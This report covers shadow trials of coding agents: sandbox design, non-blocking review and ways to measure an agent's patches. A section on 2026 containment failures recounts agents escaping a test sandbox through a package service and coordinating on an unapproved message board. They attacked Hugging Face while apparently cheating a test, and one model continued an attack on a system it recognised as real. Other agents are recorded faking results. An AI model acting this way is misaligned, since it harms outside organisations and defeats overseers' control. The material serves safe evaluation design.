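Any restriction that makes the run safer can also make it less like the work the agent would do if the team trusted it. GitHub describes denying an agent access to secrets as a direct trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding needs compilers, scripts and much of the repository's state. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* instead recommends giving the agent the tools, secrets and network access that a developer would have, since an agent that can't run tests or reach services can't check its own work. The companies are addressing different problems, since GitHub is worried about text from strangers in public repositories, while Cursor wants pull requests that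 are ready to merge.

In the discount bug, the discount may apply twice only when the payment provider responds slowly and the shop repeats its request. In a sandbox without access to the provider, the agent never sees this fault. It may give up or fix something else, and the record will show a failure that the sandbox caused. The team could replace the provider with a mock, a small program that returns prepared answers. But a mock reproduces only the behaviour its author knew about, and the author probably didn't think of the slow response.

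Restricting which code the agent can see has a similar effect. Cursor argues that an agent confined to one repository is of limited use to large companies, whose changes often span several. If the shop keeps its payment code in a second repository, an agent that sees only the first may write a fix that breaks the payment code.

A looser sandbox distorts the record in other ways, because the agent may find the developer's fix online, as happened in the replays described earlier, or change a real system. Restrictions can also be less effective than they look. The software company Zup found that blocking one of its agent's tools achieves little if another tool can do the same job.

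A reasonable compromise is to give the agent realistic services that have no real consequences. Many payment providers offer test accounts that behave like live ones but move no money. The shop could add a copy of its database with invented customers, and a mail server that stores messages without sending them. The credentials for these services should work nowhere else, so that a leak does little harm. The team can also run the developer's finished fix in the agent's sandbox. If it works in production but fails in the sandbox, the environment is at fault, and the team should not count the agent's failure on that ticket.

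### The containment failures of 2026

Shadow mode depends on the sandbox keeping everything the agent does from reaching the outside world. Two AI companies reported in the summer of 2026 that sandboxes had failed to do this in their own tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the more serious case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. The sandbox blocked the internet but let the agents install software through an internal package service, which had internet access. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to escape the sandbox. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying to pass the test by cheating.

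OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days at the company investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers caution that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

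This incident does not directly show how risky an ordinary coding trial would be, because the agents had instructions to hack, they ran with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

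Even so, most coding sandboxes have the same weak point, the package service. An agent fixing the discount bug needs packages, so the team will usually allow a package service through the firewall, and that service becomes part of the barrier. If many agents share it, they may also be able to share answers through it, and the team could mistake copied solutions for independent ones.

The earliest signs of trouble also came from outside hacking tests. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training needed linked files to complete a spreadsheet, but the sandbox blocked it from opening them. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. A few days later, another agent left a note in the package service asking for a file it couldn't reach. Coding agents routinely encounter missing files and blocked services. In the July test, too, the trouble centred on tasks the agents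 couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

A sandbox that makes a ticket impossible to complete may encourage the agent to test the sandbox's limits, so the agent needs an acceptable way to stop. GitHub's workflows always include outputs for reporting missing tools or data, and a team should count such a report as a correct result if the resource really was missing.

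OpenAI was also slow to recognise the problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In late June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they advised that the test could continue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A company that knows of no side effects from its shadow trial may not have looked for them.

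After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment, so they didn't need to find a clever way out.

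The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The case shows that a single wrong setting can leave a sandbox open for months without anyone noticing, though one in 23,500 is not an estimate of the risk in a coding trial, where nobody asks the agent to attack anything.

It also shows that what a team tells its agent can be dangerous. The models had read that everything around them was a simulation, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. A team should still not tell its agent that nothing is live, because this may be false and may remove a reason for caution.

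The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The count combines these kinds of misconduct, so it doesn't show how often agents escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

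A company planning a shadow trial should therefore test beforehand that the sandbox has no outside effects. Engineers can run a program inside it that tries to reach the internet, the production database and the other agents' files, and confirm that every attempt fails. They should repeat the test whenever the configuration changes. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose because it considers no single one fully reliable. In the shop's case, a firewall might block access to the payment provider, and the sandbox would also hold no credentials that the provider accepts, so one mistake would not be enough to charge a customer.

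GitHub records network traffic at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway, so a team can reconstruct a run even if the agent's own account of it is wrong. These logs help only if someone acts on them. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A shadow trial needs a similar rule that someone must stop the run when the firewall logs a connection that should have been impossible, even if developers are free to leave the agent's patches unread.

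## What does non-blocking review mean, and what does it cost developers?

Developers use "non-blocking review" for two arrangements in which nobody waits for a review, but the risks are very different. In shadow mode, colleagues may read the agent's patch or ignore it, and an unread patch has no effect. Elsewhere, the term means merging the patch into the shared codebase first and reviewing it later, if at all, so an unread patch may already be in use by customers.

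An organisation that lets an agent merge code before review has already given it autonomy. A manager told that an agent's work gets non-blocking review should ask what happens to a patch that nobody reads.

### Ship, Show and Ask

Developers were merging code before review long before they had coding agents. Rouan Wilsenach described one version of this practice, which he had used with his own teams, under the name Ship / Show / Ask. In his text, included in *A modern branching strategy*, the developer picks one of three options for every change. With Ship, she puts the change straight into the main codebase and relies on CI to catch mistakes. With Show, she opens a pull request, lets the automated checks run and merges without waiting for review, and her colleagues comment afterwards. Ask is the conventional pull request, which waits for someone's approval.

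In *Challenging the Pull Request Orthodoxy*, Blodgett quotes Wilsenach's examples of when to Ship, Show or Ask. Candidates for Ship include an unremarkable bug fix, a documentation update and a feature that follows an established pattern. Show suits an interesting bug or a new technique that colleagues might learn from, and Ask is for changes the developer is unsure about. She might ship the fix for the discount bug if the cause was one missing check, but she should ask if she had to change how the shop calculates every total.

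Wilsenach argues against requiring approval for every change because waiting for it takes time, and when the queue is long, either the feedback gets worse or the work slows down. He says reviewers tire of the number of pull requests, stop paying attention and click "Approve". He reports that non-blocking review worked well for his teams but gives no measurements.

The method relies on the developer to judge her own work. She knows how sure she is of the change, and her colleagues can ask her about it the next day. An agent that chose Ship would be setting its own level of supervision, so someone else has to decide which of its changes may skip approval. All three options can end with the change in the codebase, so none of them is shadow mode.

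### Comments and approvals

GitHub's assistant Copilot can review a pull request, usually in under 30 seconds, and leave comments on it. According to an earlier version of GitHub's instructions, Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which neither counted as an approval nor blocked a merge, so the developer could carry on without reading it.

By default, Copilot's reviews do not count towards the approvals a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that a team can let Copilot submit approvals that do count. The feature is in public preview. Every Copilot review also contains an "approval assessment", which is Copilot's opinion on whether the change is ready and has no effect on merging.

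Developers don't have to read Copilot's review when approvals are off. If approvals are on and the repository requires only one, a change can merge without anyone except its author having read it. In August, GitHub (2026) also extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. A team that uses both features should check whether a change can go from ticket to production without any person reading it.

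According to GitHub's documentation for the 2025 preview of its coding agent, the person who assigned an issue to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request in a repository with required approvals. Otherwise, one developer could have requested a change and approved it without a second person seeing it.

An agent's review comments can delay a merge even if they don't count as approvals. GitHub lets a team require developers to resolve every review comment before merging, and Copilot's comments work the same way as people's comments. Under that rule, a developer may have to resolve an agent's comment before merging her fix, so a team running a shadow trial should keep the agent's comments out of live pull requests.

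### Meta's two trials

Optional reading still takes time if people feel they ought to do it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence, from a test at Meta of a tool called MetaMateCR. When a reviewer comments on a colleague's change, the tool writes a patch that carries out the request. For example, if a reviewer asked the developer of the discount fix to handle an empty basket, the tool would add the code, and she could accept it with a click or ignore it and write the code herself.

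Meta first ran a randomised controlled trial to detect harm, which it calls a safety trial. From 17 October to 21 November 2024, it compared reviews without AI patches to reviews with patches written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both reviewers and authors could see. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review (p = .029, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the patches had no effect). Reviewers also spent 6.7% longer looking at each change (p well below .001), according to the paper's results table, although its text gives 5.5% for this measure too. The total time from publishing a change to closing it rose by 3.0%, which could be chance (p = .095).

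Meta withdrew the tool and investigated. Reviews took longer when the page displayed more AI suggestions, even if people looked at them without accepting or rejecting any. Engineers said the design forced them to read and check every AI patch before they accepted a change. A reviewer who had written one sentence asking for a correction now had to check the AI's patch as well, and felt responsible for it because her comment had prompted it.

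In the next trial, which ran from 22 November into December, Meta collapsed the patch on the reviewer's screen. Reviewers could still open it, and the author saw it in full. Time in review rose by 0.4%, viewing time by 1.2% and total time by 0.3%, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7% in October, so collapsing the patches for reviewers did not noticeably reduce how often authors applied them.

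Maddila and colleagues conclude that the collapsed design is safe, but the trial evidence is slightly too weak to prove it. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a 95% range of about −4% to +7% for the change in viewing time, so the true effect could be zero or about as large as in October. The engineers' explanation makes it likely that collapsing the patches helped, but a company copying the design should measure its own review times.

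MetaMateCR did not run in shadow mode, because an accepted patch became part of a live change. This may have made reviewers feel more obliged to check the patches, since they have less reason to check one they know can't ship. Even so, a team can make a shadow trial less work for its developers by putting the agent's patch behind a link and not assigning anyone to review it.

### From comment to applied patch

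Meta's figures also show how much agent output can fail to become useful code. A language model first decides whether a review comment calls for a code change. A comment such as "nice fix" does not. For each comment that calls for a change, another model writes a patch. Meta then builds the software with the patch, runs automatic checks and tests, and shows the patch if it passes or if the reviewer has explicitly approved it. The code's author then decides whether to apply it. Meta counts a patch as applied if the author accepts it on screen or if the same code appears at the same lines in the final version.

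Before releasing each model, Meta tested it offline on 206 past comments. Senior engineers had selected comments that gave clear instructions and that a human had answered with an accurate fix. A model's fix counted as an exact match only if the resulting file was identical to the human's. Meta compared GPT-4o with two versions of its own model, Llama, that it had trained further on internal code and on past pairs of comments and fixes.

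| Model | Exact match offline | Applied, as a share of comments needing a code change | Applied, as a share of patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama, 2,900 training pairs | 63% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama, 64,000 training pairs | 68% | 19.8% | 28.7% |

The live figures for GPT-4o come from the November trial. The paper's introduction puts the share applied for that model at 13%, which conflicts with the paper's results.

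The best model's offline score implied more than three times as many applied patches as Meta got. The offline scores probably understate how many patches were acceptable, because under exact matching a correct patch fails if it only names a variable differently. Part of the gap arises because the offline test used comments selected for clarity, and part because the live count misses patches that developers reworked before using. Some developers had probably also written the correction themselves by the time the patch appeared, as often happened with Meta's agent for test failures.

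The improvement from GPT-4o to the best model came about equally from Meta showing patches for more comments and from code authors applying a larger share of the patches they saw. Judging from the live figures, Meta showed a patch for about half of the relevant comments with GPT-4o and about 69% with the best model. However, Meta released both Llama versions to everyone without a control group, so these comparisons are between different months as well as different models.

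### Withholding weak patches

Developers at Meta did not use at least 70% of the patches they saw. One way to waste less of their time is to show them fewer patches. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested two filters on Google's repair agent, which attempted each of 174 human-reported bugs 20 times. Without a filter, an average of 11% of attempts passed a test the agent had not seen, so a developer would have had to read about nine patches to find a good one.

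Before the agent starts, the abstention filter uses a language model to estimate the probability that the agent will succeed, based only on the bug report. The model gives higher estimates to reports that describe the problem clearly, point to the faulty code and suggest a small fix, following five guidelines that Google's engineers wrote after studying 50 other bugs. The agent skips any bug with an estimate below 50%. This left 39 of the 174 bugs and raised the success rate to about 21%.

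The validation filter first rejects any finished patch that breaks the build or fails existing tests. A language model then describes what a correct fix should do, using the bug report and the original files but not the human's fix. In a second call, the model compares the patch and its test results with that description and gives a verdict, which the system uses to calculate a confidence score. Google can set the minimum score a patch needs to be shown to anyone.

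With both filters and a moderately strict threshold, patches for 25 bugs remained, and 35% of the patches were successful. The strictest threshold left patches for 12 bugs, with a success rate of 53%. A developer would then read about two patches to find a successful one, but would see no patches for 162 of the 174 bugs.

The filters also discard good work. Cambronero and colleagues measured how many of the patches that passed the hidden test also passed the validation filter. The filter accepted 54% of them based on its verdict alone, 36% at the moderately strict threshold and 16% at the strictest. A team that judged the agent by the surviving patches could easily underestimate it.

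The filter also accepts some bad patches. One bug report asked for a number to appear without its decimal point in a particular case, but the agent removed the decimal point everywhere. The model's description of a correct fix didn't limit the change to that case either, so the filter accepted the patch. When a language model checks another model's work, both may misread an ambiguous ticket in the same way.

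The validation filter helped less when a test already reproduced the bug. On 50 bugs that automatic error detectors had found, it raised the success rate of a single patch, but showing a developer four patches that passed the test worked better. At least one of the four was correct 74% of the time. Showing four patches gives the developer more to read, so it makes sense only when a fix is worth the extra attention.

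In a shadow trial, the team should filter what developers see but record everything. The agent should also attempt the bugs that an abstention filter would have excluded. Nobody has to read these patches, and the team can later compare them with the developers' fixes to see whether the filter was right.

### More code than reviewers can read

An agent's patches compete with human work for the same reviewers if a team puts them in the ordinary review queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects at a mid-sized software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months with the help of AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by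 AI.

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, about 21%, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review, and the extra code received approvals without comment, automated reviews or both.

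He and colleagues compared the AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the target was announced, the AI-written ones attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of project, but both studies point to more work for reviewers.

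The company's merge rate stayed almost flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that lighter review was harmless. Developers don't revert faults they haven't detected, and the researchers had no data on incidents or on how hard the code would be to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of the tools, so other firms may see a smaller surge.

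These were live pull requests, and a shadow trial won't necessarily create the same burden. But an agent that attempts every ticket produces at least one extra patch for each ticket the developers finish. If the team expects someone to approve every patch, its review work roughly doubles without it shipping anything more.

Many developers now use AI to cope with the volume. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes in a pull request deserved most attention. Interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because their queues are growing. The results do not show that AI review removes the problem of volume, and the tools add more to read, since 89% said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Meta's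 reviewers similarly checked its AI patches.

### Does optional review become no review?

Busy people may skip optional review, and some evidence from open-source projects supports this concern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. It also found that contributions from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

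In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample of public projects had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. This suggests that people don't necessarily stop reviewing an agent's work as they get used to it.

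But the figure depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues regard both choices as defensible and warn that such data can't be used to determine whether human oversight is growing or shrinking.

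Defenders of optional review reply that compulsory review becomes a formality. The tired reviewers Wilsenach describes clicked "Approve", and silent approvals per reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. A required approval doesn't show that anyone read the code, and it can do harm if others assume that someone did. Marking an unread patch as unread at least keeps the record accurate, although approval fatigue, discussed in a later section, is a risk in any system that relies on people to check code.

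Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on whether the patch can reach customers. For live changes, skipping review removes a safeguard, even if a weak one. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as the number of merges, and track which code people no longer read. In shadow mode, developers can ignore the agent's patches without putting customers at risk.

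The organisation still needs people to read some of those patches, because otherwise it has no human opinion of the code. It can't rely on volunteers, who will tend to open the patches that interest them. It is better to draw a small random sample each week and give a reviewer paid time to examine it. If 20 patches take 15 minutes each, the review takes five hours a week, which the team can plan for like any other work.

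## How is the agent's record measured, and how much of it is enough?

A team can judge a sampled patch by checking whether it matches the developer's, running tests on it, having a language model grade it, or asking an expert whether it is good enough to merge. Once the agent's patches are live, the team can also count how many of them developers merge. The same agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a figure such as "70% success" means little unless the team also reports which measure it used and which patches it counted.

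### Matching the developer's fix

A program can compare the agent's patch with the developer's on every ticket without anyone reading either, but two correct patches may share little text, as with the two fixes for the discount bug. One task in METR's 2025 trial on resolved open-source issues was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human's version steps through the text and counts the characters a reader would see. The agent's version lists every point where it can cut, then picks two of them. The two versions share few lines, and comparing their text doesn't show whether the agent's version works.

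A match is good evidence that the agent's patch is about as good as the developer's, but even a high match rate can be misleading if the cases were selected. Meta's tool for review comments had a 68% match rate offline, but code authors applied its patches for only about a fifth of the comments that needed a code change.

### Passing the tests

Any code that produces the expected results can pass tests, even if it is hard to read. METR's agent passed hidden tests written by a human in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could have merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still had a fault in its main function.

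These patches still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, while the original tasks had taken their human authors 1.3 hours on average. The estimates are rough and come from people who had not written the original fixes.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with maintainers, the people who decide what an open-source project merges. Four maintainers from three projects read 296 patches that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know which patches came from a person. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

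The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, agents still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, on average, and METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were correct but badly written.

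The choice of score also affects how much progress a team sees. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but a team that looked only at test results would have seen a large improvement. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them, and maintainers objected only to their quality.

The study favored the agents by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. But it also put them at a disadvantage, because each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, as human contributors usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the quality problems.

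Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests may be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. However, those issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, so a company that uses the tests from its own old pull requests should expect more such errors.

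### Using a model as the judge

A language model can read every patch, including the ones no person has time for. Its verdicts are only useful as a score if the team knows how often they are wrong, and Meta's test-failure repair agent shows how large the errors can be. Meta had engineers label 244 of the agent's patches to evaluate the model that decides which patches to pass on. The engineers found 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones, according to Maddila and colleagues. (The paper's results table appears to swap the labels of the two classes, because its rates fit these counts only the other way round.)

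When the judge rejected a patch, it was right 87% of the time, which made it useful for Meta's purpose of sparing engineers from reading bad patches. But it also passed 115 of the 187 unacceptable patches. A team that used its verdicts as a score would have reported that 66% of the patches were acceptable, while the engineers judged only 23% acceptable.

A team can correct for such errors if people have labelled a sample of patches. Let *t* be the true share of acceptable patches, *a* the share of acceptable patches that the judge passes, and *f* the share of unacceptable patches that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate is then *ta* + (1 − *t*)*f*, which gives

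*t* = (pass rate − *f*) / (*a* − *f*).

For Meta's judge, *a* is about 0.81 and *f* about 0.61, so the divisor is only 0.19. A two-point error in the measured pass rate would become an error of about ten points in *t*. The correction works much better with a judge that clearly separates good patches from bad ones.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a safeguard against invented criticism. A judge reviewing AI-written text must quote the passage it objects to. A program searches the text for the quotation, and the system drops any accusation without a match. Wu added the rule after the judge, which had seen only a sample that ended mid-word, reported that a complete document had been cut short. A coding team could similarly require a judge to name the faulty line and supply an input that makes the code fail.

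### Asking an expert

Experts can notice things that tests and models miss, but they also disagree with each other. In METR's study, maintainers accepted 68% of human patches that the projects' reviewers had already approved. The disagreement was often about final details, since maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable.

Without human patches for comparison, METR would have blamed the agents for rejections that came partly from the maintainers' strictness. A team that already mixes developers' patches into the sample without labels, to keep its reviewers unbiased, can use them for the same comparison, but it needs enough of them. METR had only 47, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and its published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

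Reviewers in a shadow trial should also record separately whether they would merge the patch and whether it would have done harm if someone had merged it unread. A clumsy but correct fix for the discount bug wastes a reviewer's time, but a fix that charges some customers twice is much worse. A manager considering letting the agent merge without approval needs to know how often it writes harmful patches.

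### What merge rates measure

Nobody merges the agent's patches in shadow mode, so merge rates come from agents that are already live. Most public figures are based on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced a first version with 456,535 pull requests, collected up to 22 June 2025. It compared agents with people in projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks for projects they like).

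| Author | Pull requests | Merged, out of all | Merged, out of those merged or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 6,600 | 76.8% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 62% |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 71% |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Devin ranks above Copilot when every pull request is counted, but below it when only those with a decision are. Almost 30% of Copilot's pull requests had been neither merged nor rejected, presumably because they were still open when the researchers collected the data.

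Later studies used a larger version of the dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) extended in *AIDev* to 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025. It includes a curated set of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars. From that set, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only pull requests that were closed, belonged to projects with permissive licences, and had a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Among the 7,156 that remained, Copilot's merge rate was 68%.

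The merge rate also depends on how researchers find the pull requests. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 52.5% in the table. Only 54.9% of the merged pull requests, or about 46% of all 567, were merged without further changes.

Projects sometimes reject an agent's pull request for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of rejected agent pull requests, which found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the build or tests failed. A duplicate may still contain a correct fix. Another study it cites found that code that didn't work was the main cause among rejected pull requests that had review comments. *Understanding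 the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents, but this doesn't mean that 46% of the fixes were faulty.

A merge doesn't prove that the code was good, either. Half of the Codex pull requests that people merged were merged within 18 minutes of opening, compared with a median of 3.9 hours for human-written ones. Li and colleagues note that this speed could mean either that the code was obviously correct or that the review was superficial. They also found that Copilot's own review bot produced 91% of the automated reviews on Copilot's pull requests. A reviewer from the same company as the agent may miss the same errors.

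All these figures describe agents from the first half of 2025, so they are of little use for choosing an agent now. A team that quotes its own merge rate should report the date, how it chose the pull requests, how many are still open, and how many its developers edited before merging.

### When people choose what to review

When review is optional, a team knows the results only for the patches someone chose to open. Suppose its agent writes 300 patches and the developers open 60 of them, mostly short patches in code they know. Of those, 57 turn out to be good, a success rate of 95%. If only half of the other 240 are good, the agent's real success rate is 59%. The 60 reviews can't reveal this gap, even if they are all careful and correct.

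The error can also go the other way, for instance if developers mostly open patches that look suspicious. More volunteers will not help if they choose patches the same way.

The public data has the same weakness. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 39.7% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's curated set drew a review or comment from an account other than their author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests from popular projects and removed 1,249 that had no human comments. Removing them makes sense in a study of why people merge or reject pull requests, but the results describe only the pull requests that people discussed.

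A weekly random sample removes this bias only if someone has to review every patch in it. A program should draw the sample from all finished patches, and reviewers should not be able to swap a long or confusing patch for an easier one. If reviewers approve 48 of 60 sampled patches but don't review the other 12, the sample's success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

### Meta's repair agent in production

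Meta combined random sampling with ordinary review when it introduced its test-failure repair agent. The agent first worked on a random 10% of the test failures that arrived as tasks, then 50%, then all of them. Starting at 10% limited how much of the engineers' time a faulty agent could waste, and choosing the failures at random made the early results representative of the work.

In the early stages, the team that built the agent checked random samples of its patches by hand to judge whether each had correctly solved its task. Random sampling is the right way to avoid review-selection bias, because it doesn't depend on which patches engineers chose to open. However, Maddila and colleagues don't report the sample sizes or the results, and the team may have been inclined to judge its own agent leniently.

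The published results therefore come from ordinary review. In those three months, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them, about 80%, and landed 405 ("landing" is Meta's term for merging). The landed patches were 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

Engineers never reviewed the other 304 patches, and Maddila and colleagues suggest that more reviewers might have raised the landing rate. The rate would have stayed at 25.5% if engineers had landed none of the 304, and risen to 44.6% if they had landed all of them. The rate with full review would probably have been nearer the low end, because engineers landed less than a third of the patches they did review, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

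Meta treated the review rate as a sign of quality, reasoning that engineers spend time only on patches that look worthwhile. But some patches went unread because nobody knew who should review them. One engineer wrote that they had no context for a change and asked a colleague to find a suitable reviewer. Meta then worked with other teams on incentives to review more AI-generated code. This was sensible, but a review rate that depends on incentives no longer measures how interesting the patches are.

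Before the release, the agent solved 42.3% of a test set of 123 past failures in a single attempt. With no feedback from tests or code-checking tools, it solved only 28.5%. The offline 42.3% and the live 25.5% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the agent got worse in production. The offline figure is the share of failures for which the agent made the tests pass. The live figure is the share of published patches that engineers landed, and every published patch had already passed the failing test, the judge and CI. The live figure leaves out failures for which the agent published nothing, so the agent must have resolved less than 25.5% of all test failures.

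The offline set was also easier in one respect, because Meta had included only failures that a human had fixed by changing the product's code, not the test. In production, the test itself was sometimes wrong, and reviewers complained that the agent had changed the product to satisfy it. In response, Meta experimented with letting the agent edit tests. It also added a check for patches that mostly undid the change that had broken the test.

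### The rule of three

Even if reviewers find no harmful patches in a properly drawn sample, the agent's true rate of harmful patches could be above zero, because the sample could be clean by luck. The rule of three gives the highest plausible rate.

Let *p* be the chance that any one task produces a harmful patch. The chance that a task is clean is 1 − *p*. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians stop treating a value of *p* as plausible once it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is the value at which

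(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 300 tasks with no harmful changes, the 95% upper bound on the agent's rate of harm is about 3/300, or 1%. An agent that did harm on exactly 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If the shop gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate would mean about ten harmful changes in that time. The real number may well be lower, or zero, but the trial is too small to rule out ten.

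This calculation assumes that someone checked all 300 patches. If reviewers checked a random 60 and found none harmful, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, which allows up to 50 harmful changes a month. If developers chose the 60 themselves, the check puts no bound on the other 240, which could all be harmful.

Low failure rates take a long time to establish. At 20 reviewed patches a week, the shop needs 15 weeks to review 300. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, or one harmful change a month, it would need 3,000 clean patches and almost three years. The shop would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

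A record that includes failures is still useful. With one harmful patch among *n*, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. One harmful patch in 300 tasks therefore puts the bound at 1.6%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise harmful patches. If they catch only half, a clean record of 300 patches gives a bound of about 2%. The shop can estimate the share they catch by adding patches with known faults to the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

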